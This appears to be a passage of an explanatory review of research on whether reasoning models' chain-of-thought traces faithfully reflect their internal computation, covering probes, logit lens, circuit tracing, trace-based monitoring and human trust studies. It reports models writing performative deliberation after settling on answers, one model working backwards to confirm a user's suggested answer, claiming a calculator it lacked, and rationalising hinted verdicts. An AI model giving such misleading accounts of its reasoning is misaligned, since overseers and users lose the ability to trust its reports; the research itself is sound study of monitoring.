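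They also object to treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort. A model trained on complicated mazes failed on 95 of 100 grids with no maze, where the path is trivial, and often kept writing until it ran out of space. The length of its traces seemed to depend more on how unfamiliar a problem was than on how hard it was. They add that R1's training method shares the reward equally among the tokens, which may encourage longer traces.

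Their alternative is to treat the trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. For a task $T$, the model learns to write some text $PA$ such that

$$P(\text{correct answer}\mid T+PA)>P(\text{correct answer}\mid T)$$

This condition doesn't require $PA$ to make sense to people. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter. The group calls the idea speculative. It also fits almost any finding, because a trace whose steps actually solved the problem would satisfy the inequality too. To compete with the ordinary view, the idea would have to predict which edits to a trace change the answer.

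In Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gives the strongest reply, saying that the company's model reasons as a human would. He points to the chain of thought that OpenAI released with its 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. But the released text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. It is therefore poor evidence of how the original model found the argument, though it can show that the argument is good.

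Bubeck also dismisses critical studies from 2025, especially work by Apple researchers that found reasoning models failed on surprisingly simple puzzles. He attributes those failures to a training quirk in now-obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. This is a fair objection to old claims about what models can't do, and every researcher Quanta interviewed accepted that negative results from small, open models may not carry over to the newest ones. But it doesn't rebut the maze experiments, because the models with irrelevant traces got the answers right.

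Others in the article hold views closer to Kambhampati's. Pavel Izmailov, of Anthropic and New York University, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful traces. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that traces improve accuracy, but says that the text isn't necessarily faithful and that much of it can be removed. She thinks the importance of faithfulness depends on the use. A tool that predicts protein structures can be valuable without explaining its predictions, but in research more generally people want the right answer for the right reason.

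Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a trace can have a meaning people understand, but argue that it doesn't have to, and that any match with the model's computation may be a coincidence carried over from human writing. They recommend checking solutions independently and not relying on traces to monitor safety until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the words correspond to internal computations. Editing experiments can show that an answer depends on certain words, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out what it does with them.

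## Readings of the model's internal activity

Changing the text of a trace doesn't show whether the model already had its answer when it began to write. The second pen model retrieves 54 from memory, so its internal vectors should contain some sign of 54 while it is still counting boxes in its text. The first pen model has to work out the answer, so the sign should appear later. Researchers have several ways to look for this sign.

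### Finding an answer before the model writes it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a model's final answer from its internal vectors, using many traces whose final answers they know. If the probe also succeeds on new questions, the vectors contain information about the answer. Failure doesn't rule this out, because the information may be in a form the probe can't read. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried two designs on DeepSeek-R1's answers to four-option questions. A probe that read one position at a time was right 32% of the time, little better than guessing. An attention probe, which learns which positions matter and combines them, was right 88% of the time.

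The logit lens converts a vector from an earlier layer into token scores, a step the network normally performs only after its last layer. The result is roughly the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The method needs no training and works best when the answer is a single token.

Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps of a computation as well as its result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, built from "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts such as Texas. They then graphed which features activated which others on a given prompt. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path in the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The graph describes the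 substitute, so they tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

Forced early answering is the truncation test from the previous section, repeated at many points in a trace. It doesn't read the internal vectors, but it is a useful check on probes. A probe might partly work out the answer itself, whereas a forced answer comes from the model. However, an abrupt cut is unfamiliar to models, and they often answer badly after one, especially small ones.

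### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues applied all of these except circuit tracing and the logit lens to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The easy questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and mostly required recall. The hard questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, and usually required several steps. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU traces and tested them on 528 other MMLU questions and 157 GPQA-Diamond questions.

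For comparison, a text-only monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each trace up to a given point and predicted which option the model would choose. It was instructed not to solve the question or treat discussion of an option as a preference for it, and to reply "N/A" if the model hadn't yet shown which option it was leaning toward.

On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. Before R1 had written a word, the probe predicted with more than 90% confidence that R1 would choose option B. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning text that still reads as deliberation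 after the model has internally settled on its answer.

They measure it with a performativity rate. They divide each trace into 20 equal parts and compare how fast the two methods' accuracy rises in each part:

$$\text{performativity rate}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{b=1}^{20}\left|\,s_b^{\text{probe}}-s_b^{\text{monitor}}\right|$$

$s_b$ is the slope of a smoothed accuracy curve in part $b$. A rate near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the probe's accuracy improves. A high rate on these questions means the monitor's accuracy rose slowly while the probe could already decode the answer.

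| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy (MMLU) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easy (MMLU) | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for R1. It is less clear for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the hard questions is still about half its rate on the easy ones. The measure compares the slopes of the probe and the monitor, not their levels, so if the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout, the rate would be zero.

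The probes were less accurate on the hard questions, averaging 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, so they could have missed answers that the models already had. The forced answers ease this concern because they show the same contrast and don't depend on the probe's training. They also help guard against the possibility that the probe worked out the answers itself. The study's own control for this, a probe trained on random labels, scored 28%, but it is a weaker safeguard because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions. That probe would have failed even if it were capable of working out answers.

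The results also depended on model size. Boppana and colleagues ran the easy questions on smaller models trained to imitate R1. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe did little better than chance at the start of a trace, and its accuracy rose sharply only in the second half. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models depended less on their traces. How easy a question is depends on the model, so a trace that one model needs to reach its answer might be largely unnecessary for another.

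Boppana and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers are relevant, truthful and clear, and say no more than necessary. Training that rewards correct answers encourages a model to stay on topic and mostly avoid falsehoods, because errors and digressions can lead to a wrong answer. It does much less to encourage the model to be brief or to say so when it reaches a conclusion early. The result would be a coherent trace that continues after the model has reached its answer.

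### Changes of mind

Kambhampati's group doubted that an "aha" in a trace corresponds to any insight inside the model. Boppana and colleagues tested this by using the monitor to mark backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations as turning points. They then picked out the traces on easy questions in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. For R1, 215 of 522 traces met this criterion, and they had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

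This is evidence for trusting the text. If "wait" and "aha" were only habits of style, they should be about as common in both groups. In one example of a real change, R1 was working out the output of a line of Python code. The probe's confidence in an answer that would be right in Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38, the text began to discuss how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

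According to the paper's abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the rates above differ by a factor of only about two. If the traces in both groups were equally long, finding a turning point would raise the probability that an R1 trace belonged to the less confident group from 59% to about 76%. A turning point is therefore useful evidence, but an "aha" can still appear in a trace where the probe's confidence stayed steady throughout.

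The timing is also unclear. Boppana and colleagues checked whether turning points came within ten steps of a 20% change in the probe's confidence. R1 reconsidered twice as often after such a change on the easy questions, but not on the hard ones. Results for GPT-OSS differed, and changing the window or the threshold altered the pattern. So these phrases indicate that a model was less certain somewhere in the trace, but they don't reliably show that it changed its mind at that sentence.

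### Comparing the timing step by step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, science and general knowledge. At the end of each written step, they used the logit lens to read the probability $p_t$ of the correct answer's token. They counted the model as committed if this was above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet, setting $a_t$ to 1 if it had and 0 if not. Their measure is the share of the $T$ steps on which the two match:

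$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\,(p_t>0.3)\ \text{matches}\ (a_t=1)\,\big]$$

Suppose a trace has six steps, the lens reading first passes 0.3 at step 2, and the answer first appears in the text at step 6. The lens and the text match at steps 1 and 6 but not at steps 2 to 5, so agreement is 33%.

Average agreement was 61.9%. It ranged from 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task called ProsQA, and varied much more between benchmarks than between models. Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping categories. The largest, at 58.0%, was "confabulated steps", which they describe as text the model writes after its answer has settled.

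In one example, a model had to find which of five runners had the greatest average speed. The lens gave the correct name, Evelyn, a probability of 0.97 at the first step. The model then calculated the speeds over ten more steps, made no mistakes, and concluded that the answer was Evelyn. The trace is coherent, but if the lens is accurate, the model reached its answer before doing the calculation that appears to produce it.

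Li and colleagues use "confabulated" only for the timing pattern, not to mean that the steps are invented, and they don't claim that such steps do no computational work. Even the timing is less certain than the 58.0% suggests, because a step enters this category if the lens and the text disagree and the probability moves by less than 0.02, even when that probability is low. Li and colleagues estimate that 85.4% of these steps come from traces in which the lens did not pass the threshold two or more steps ahead of the text. In some of these traces, the text may have mentioned the right answer while the lens still gave it a low probability. They report this reversed order for their general-knowledge benchmark.

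The measure also tracks only the correct answer's token. If a model is heading for a wrong answer and never mentions the right one, the lens and the text can match at every step without showing when the model settled on its answer. Even when the model reaches the correct answer, the token's probability may not show when it found the solution. In another example, a model used a standard inequality to show that an expression was at least 16. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16. The lens seems to have detected that the model was about to state the answer, not that it had found it.

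ProsQA raises a similar doubt. Models scored close to zero on it without a trace and above 94% with one, yet the lens often indicated that they had committed to an answer long before the text gave it, in one case by the first step. It is hard to see how a model could have reached an answer so early when it almost never gets that answer without writing. The study's claim that traces help most where their timing is least faithful also depends on ProsQA, since the correlation is −0.42 with ProsQA and +0.09 without it.

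Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 changed mean agreement by less than 0.3 percentage points. Reasoning training had no consistent effect. Agreement for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output was about the same as for ordinary models of the same design at 7 billion parameters, 5.6 points higher at 14 billion and 10.6 points lower at 32 billion. A single benchmark accounts for most of the drop at 32 billion.

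Li and colleagues also tested whether models use the text in these steps. In 1,733 traces, they replaced one step flagged as confabulated with text of the same length from a different problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered it by about 2 points. The flagged steps therefore mattered less, but the difference is small because replacing almost any single step had little effect. On the logic problems, replacing a flagged step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so a flagged step can still affect the answer.

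### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Circuit tracing can show where a figure in a trace came from. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a result that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. In the prompt, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the user also asked the model to double-check.

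The trace gives 0.8 as the cosine, then multiplies:

$$\cos(23423)\approx0.8,\qquad 5\times0.8=4$$

A reader sees a value, a multiplication and a result that confirms the user's. The graph shows a different order. Features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 combined to produce the 0.8:

$$5x=4\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{4}{5}=0.8$$

The model therefore chose its cosine value, 0.8, to fit the answer. The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model consistently wrote a trace that led to the new one.

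The 0.8 may well have helped the model write the final 4, as a figure on scratch paper helps with the next line. But the trace is misleading about where the 0.8 came from. It is also worthless as a check on the user's answer, because the model's confirmation is not independent of that answer.

The same model behaved differently when it needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which is 8, and using that to reach 0.8. When the researchers again varied the answer suggested in the prompt, the model sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and ended with the correct answer. This trace describes how the model got 0.8, unlike the earlier trace, which also contains 0.8.

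In a third version, the model had to find the cosine without a suggested answer. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the model was probably guessing, although the method could have missed one.

Other research shows how a model can use what it writes. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in models, describes attention heads that pick up intermediate results from earlier tokens. In a counting task, one such head reads "Step 4" so that the model can write "Step 5". For the pen trace to be faithful, the network would have to use this mechanism to read 84 back from the text before subtracting 30.

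The Haiku case shows that a model can reason backwards while appearing to reason forwards, but not that this is common. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, chose their examples from those successes, and had a good idea beforehand of what they would find. Their method doesn't explain how attention selects information, so it can't show why the model used the hint. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of words.

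### Flagging unfaithful traces automatically

Using a trained classifier is much faster than tracing circuits by hand. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) applied such classifiers, called probes, to several families of models whose prompts contained a hint. Before a model wrote any of its trace, the probes could predict whether it would rationalise the hinted answer, including in cases where this was hard to tell from the trace.

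*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presented a detector called VERITAS. It uses a method related to the logit lens to estimate which words an internal vector makes the model more likely to produce later. Wang, He and colleagues compared pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question and found words whose internal signals differed between the two. A simple classifier then labelled new traces based on how strong those signals were and how they changed across layers and over the trace.

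The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful traces and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. The judges are small language models that read only the text.

| Traces | VERITAS on Qwen3-4B | VERITAS on Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen judge | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints (BonaFide) | 85.2% | 88.4% | 58.1% | 42.5% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 76.5% | 72.0% | 67.3% | 53.6% |
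| Logic (LogiQA) | 71.9% | 68.8% | 60.6% | 59.1% |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76.8% | 77.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% |
| Hard biomedical questions (HLE-Bio) | 64.1% | 62.1% | 44.4% | 47.9% |

VERITAS clearly outperforms these judges, but it mostly doesn't measure the computation that produced the traces. Wang and colleagues fed finished traces to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded those two models' internal activity. Other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written most of the traces. If one of those models had reached an answer internally without stating it, Qwen's activity would not reflect that answer unless the text contained some sign of it.

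The labels have a similar limitation. On BonaFide, where the detector did best, a trace counts as faithful if its text acknowledges relying on the hint. On the other four sets, the labels are expert annotators' judgments. The results therefore suggest that a small model's internal activity as it reads a trace contains clues that are absent from its written verdict. They are much weaker evidence that a detector can recover another model's hidden computation.

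### Decodable information may go unused

Probes and lenses find information inside a model, but the model may not use it. The pen exercise is so familiar that even the first pen model might weakly predict 54 from the start, then ignore that prediction and subtract using the 84 in its own text. A probe could find 54 early in both this model and the one that relies on memory. Forced answering has the same limitation, since it shows that a model could have answered when it was interrupted, not that its later answer came from the same source.

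Changing the internal information is a better test. Li and colleagues removed the part of the internal vector that corresponds to the correct answer's token and let the model continue. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter model on ProsQA, where 11 of 20 answers switched between right and wrong. On the hard science questions, between 0% and 10% of answers switched. They report results for the intervention strength that most affected the answer's probability, which may exaggerate the effect.

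Some of the altered responses became repeated fragments of the answer, so part of the effect may come from damage to the model's ability to write. Removing the direction for a token would also make that token harder to produce, however the model had reached it. The experiment shows that this part of the vector matters for giving the answer, but not that an early commitment caused the answer. The changes to Claude 3.5 Haiku are more convincing because they had the specific effects we would expect if the model had calculated backward. There is no comparable test for Boppana and colleagues' large models, so early decoding is good evidence that the answer was available but weaker evidence that the rest of the trace did not contribute to it.

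### Text after settling may be a check

A model that is fairly sure of an answer may still go through the alternatives, as a person might. Li and colleagues reply that in 314 traces with confabulated steps, the model's preferred answer never changed during those steps. If the model had been checking, they argue, some checks should have led to a revision. But a step counts as confabulated only if the probability of the correct answer hardly moves, so a check that led to a revision would usually be excluded. A check that confirmed a correct answer would leave that probability unchanged.

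Later text clearly matters in some cases. In the Python trace, the model corrected itself after the probe had reached 90% confidence. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to verify each step. This raised Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on 40 hard science questions from 10% to 62.5%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on logic problems from 87.5% to 65%.

On easy questions, R1 seems to gain little accuracy on average from reasoning further once the probe can predict the answer with high confidence. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's traces as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU. Any checking R1 did after that point may still have corrected some individual answers.

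Checking could explain why a model keeps writing, but the trace could still be an inaccurate report. If R1 had written that "New World Order" was probably option B and that it would now check the others, the text would have matched the probe. Instead, it wrote that it needed to recall the term, so a reader would think the question was still open.

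## Whether readers can recover the computation from the text

Someone may read a trace to find out whether the answer is right or how the model reached it. Checking the argument is often enough to tell whether the answer is right, but to find out how the model reached it, the reader has to work out which of the written steps the model used. Researchers have tested readers on both tasks, and performance on one is weak evidence of performance on the other.

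### Picking the sentence that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence of a trace affects a later one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote traces for 15 GSM8K problems, and both models solved all of them. The researchers then chose a target sentence $s_t$ in a trace, deleted one earlier sentence $s_c$, and had the model write the target again from what remained. They counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence if its meaning changed:

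$$s_c\rightarrow s_t\iff M(q,\;s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}\text{ without }s_c)\not\approx s_t$$

Here $q$ is the question and $M$ is the model's next sentence. The model always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not have caused any change. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale, and the researchers used only the clear cases, those rated at most 2 or at least 8.

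Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin after that deletion.

Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. A technical background, familiarity with reasoning text and time spent on a question made no measurable difference. Pooling the votes helped a little, since the most popular option was right on 40% of the questions. But it was also right on 40% of the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, so strong agreement did not make the popular answer more likely to be right.

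The average combines very different results for the two models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen's, while guessing would yield about 25% on each. Participants seem to have read the traces in a consistent way that worked fairly well on one set of questions and led them to wrong options on the other. There were only 50 questions in total, so the choice of questions may explain some of the gap.

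### Misreading the reasoning or mispredicting the next sentence

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find how many metres he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
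- D: an announcement that the first thing to do is understand the components

The correct answer is C, though B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres. Without C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B had no such effect, probably because the question, still in the prompt, also gives the 60 metres.

A reader who picks B may still understand how the model solved the problem. The model may have taken the 60 from B when B was there, just as it may use either 54 in the pen trace. Sentence C affected whether the model repeated a given fact at this point or began to plan. Either way, the model still had to multiply 3 × 3 × 60, and Levy and colleagues did not test whether the deletion changed the final answer.

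Always choosing the most probable token also makes the test sensitive to small differences. Suppose "Each" has a probability of 0.51 as the next word and "So" has 0.49. Almost any deletion could make "So" more probable, and the model would then continue the sentence from "So". The test would record a dependence even though the deletion had barely changed the model's probabilities.

In another question, the model has to price 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. It correctly reaches $64 and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this depended on the line that works out the discounted price, but it depended on the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model stated the total without questioning it. "Wait" therefore may not mean that the model has found a reason to doubt its answer. A reader who misses this dependence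 could still understand the calculation, however.

Most participants saw that "Let me calculate 25% of 16" depended on the line where the model found that 16 students remained. They did worse when the trace repeated information. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by 4 to get Charleston's number. Most participants picked the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the model had repeated this just before the target sentence, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. The correct option was the sentence stating that Seattle has 20 sheep.

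The 29% figure is therefore good evidence that people can't predict how a model's next sentence would change if an earlier one were missing. It is weaker evidence for the "profound disconnect" Levy and colleagues describe between how readers interpret the text and how the models operate. Measuring how a step affects the final answer gets closer to what most readers want to know.

### Which steps changed the likely answer

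Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this effect with a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage. Let $s$ be the question and the trace so far, and let $a$ be the next step. $V(s)$ is the probability that the model, continuing from $s$, will end with the same answer that it gave in the original trace. $Q(s,a)$ is that probability once the step has been added. The step's advantage is the difference:

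$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The researchers estimated it by having the model finish the trace 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then comparing how often each set reached the original answer. This avoids both difficulties with the sprint question, because the model never has to continue from a text with a part missing, and a change in wording counts only if it changes the answer the trace is likely to reach.

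The measure can distinguish between two expressions of doubt in a trace on a competition geometry problem. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. This step left the probability of the final answer unchanged. Eighty-five steps later, the model wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

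Du and colleagues write that the two steps look equally important from the text alone. That is slightly too strong, because the second step names a particular place to look. But a reader would take both as evidence of careful checking, even though only one made a difference.

They then tested whether language models could find such steps by reading. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps met this standard in traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model run without its long reasoning mode. Four Qwen models acted as judges. Each received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one of its steps, then estimated that step's advantage. The researchers also trained versions of the judges on traces whose probabilities they had already measured.

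The scores below measure how well each judge ranked consequential steps above the rest. A perfect ranking would normally score 1, but the labels contain some noise because they come from a limited number of runs. Du and colleagues compared one half of the runs with the other and estimated that the highest achievable score was about 0.6.

| Judge | Traces | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | All | about 0.02 |
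| Smallest judge, untrained | All | 0.021 |
| Best judge, untrained | All | 0.065 |
| Trained judges | Correct final answer | 0.065–0.10 |
| Trained judges | Wrong final answer | 0.28–0.30 |

The best untrained judge did about three times as well as chance but remained far below the ceiling. Training helped much more on traces with wrong answers than on those with correct answers. In traces with wrong answers, 55–60% of the steps that the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. The figure was only 8–16% in traces with correct answers.

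One explanation is that a mistake is easier to spot than the step that made a solution work. Du and colleagues also suggest that a judge could learn to flag the line that states the final answer without understanding anything else in the trace. In wrong responses, that line is often the consequential step, because the small model tends to produce its wrong answer suddenly at the end.

The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, and the untrained ones improved with size, so today's strongest models might do better. But the trained judges hardly improved with size, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the text contains little usable information about a step's advantage.

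One reason to expect this is that advantage depends on what the model would have written otherwise, which a single trace doesn't show. The first pen model, which really calculates, would write "7 boxes hold 84 pens" in nearly every run. The step's advantage is therefore close to zero, even though the model then reads the 84 and subtracts from it. A judge who called the step important would be wrong by this measure, but right by an experiment that changed the 84 to 94. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can have no advantage. The judges' low scores show that they can't tell where a trace's outcome was in doubt, which is only part of knowing how the model reached its answer.

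The same distinction applies to another of their findings. When they turned on Qwen3-1.7B's long reasoning mode, the share of traces in which the correct answer was likely from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. In every run behind that figure, the model wrote out the rest of the trace. A high probability at the start therefore means that the model would reliably reach the answer by writing a trace. It does not show that the model already had the answer, although they describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins.

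Advantage can also show that a trace's outcome was predictable even though the trace reads like open deliberation. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, in its reasoning mode, 100 posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly. They chose posts where most readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. When they added a line saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, the share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, but the traces became only slightly shorter.

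In one of these traces, the model debates whether a cruel joke was justified, then cites the expert and clears the author. The trace would pass a hint test because it mentions the cue. But the model would almost certainly have reached the same verdict from any point in the text, though a reader could easily think the arguments about the joke decided it.

### Judging whether the answer is right

For most users, the more practical question is whether to accept the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one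 they judged correctly.

The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments after the fact.

Traces raised the acceptance of correct answers from 60.9% to 76.0%. The effect on wrong answers follows from the paper's figures for precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, so

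$$\text{wrong answers accepted}=\text{correct answers accepted}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

The group that saw traces accepted wrong answers about as often as the group that saw only answers. Precision was 53.3% for the answer-only group, which implies that it accepted 53.4% of wrong answers. For the group that saw traces, precision was 57.9%, which implies an acceptance rate of 55.3%. Another table in the paper lists these rates as 54.2% and 54.0%.

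| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. If traces were only persuasive, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen by about as much as acceptance of correct ones. They also report that traces increased false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in their table that share was lower with a trace (41.9%) than without any explanation (47.3%). Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, those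 who saw traces judged 58.9% of answers correctly, the highest figure for any group, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only answers.

The results don't establish that traces help, either. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the rise in accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4% could easily be chance. The rise in acceptance of correct answers is less likely to be chance, but people who saw a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so the trace didn't make them any better at catching errors.

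Participants who read arguments for and against each answer were as accurate as those who read the traces, but they accepted a different mix of answers. For each answer, V3 wrote up to 250 words on why it might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not. For one correct answer to an integral, the case against listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry or dropping a factor of one half, without claiming that R1 had made either. Participants who read such arguments accepted somewhat more correct answers than the answer-only group and somewhat fewer wrong ones. The drop in wrong answers accepted is again small enough to be chance, but prompting people to look for specific errors is sensible.

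V3 wrote these arguments without access to R1's trace, so they could help someone judge the answer but contained no information about how R1 had reached it. Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. When Palod and colleagues asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, 83% of responses to the one-sided arguments were yes, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual traces. The study didn't test whether anyone had understood R1's process, so these figures measure only whether participants felt they understood it.

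### Which flaws readers notice

Palod and colleagues measured whether people accepted an answer, not whether they found anything wrong with the reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked about the reasoning directly. They had GPT-4V write a chain of reasoning about each of 400 moral scenarios, which each had a picture and a short text. They left some chains unaltered and planted a flaw in others by leaving out an important premise or step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text.

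Each of 800 participants saw one chain with a verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments. The last column gives the share who missed the flaw and rated either their agreement or their trust at 5 or more.

| Chain | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Missed the flaw but relied on the model |
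|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

About 15% of participants reported errors in clean chains. Omissions raised that rate by only 24 points, compared with more than 50 for contradictions and invented details. Omissions also barely reduced agreement. Contradictions and invented details appear in the text, but to notice an omission, readers have to realise that the argument needs something it doesn't contain. Readers usually fill in missing connections themselves, which makes omissions even harder to notice.

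Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found a missing premise too obvious to need stating. In that case, not reporting an error was a reasonable judgment about the argument.

The six AI models that did the same task had similar difficulty, catching between 30% and 68% of omissions, compared with 70–94% of contradictions. In a follow-up that varied the instructions, the detection rate for omissions was 31% with a general request to look for errors and 90% with a request that specifically targeted omissions, but the targeted request also led to reports of errors in half of the clean chains.

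Participants who missed a flaw gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean chains, while those who reported one gave 1.99. People who like a verdict may read the reasoning less carefully, or people who find an error may like the verdict less as a result. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers didn't control who noticed the flaw.

Adding words such as "definitely" and "clear" to the chains lowered the share of participants who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%, but did not change how much they trusted the system. These figures appear to include chains without errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

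The researchers planted the flaws in finished text, so no model used these flawed chains to reach its verdict. They also showed each scenario with both a correct and an incorrect verdict. The experiment therefore measures how well people assess an argument, not whether they can tell what caused a model's verdict.

### Making traces easier to read

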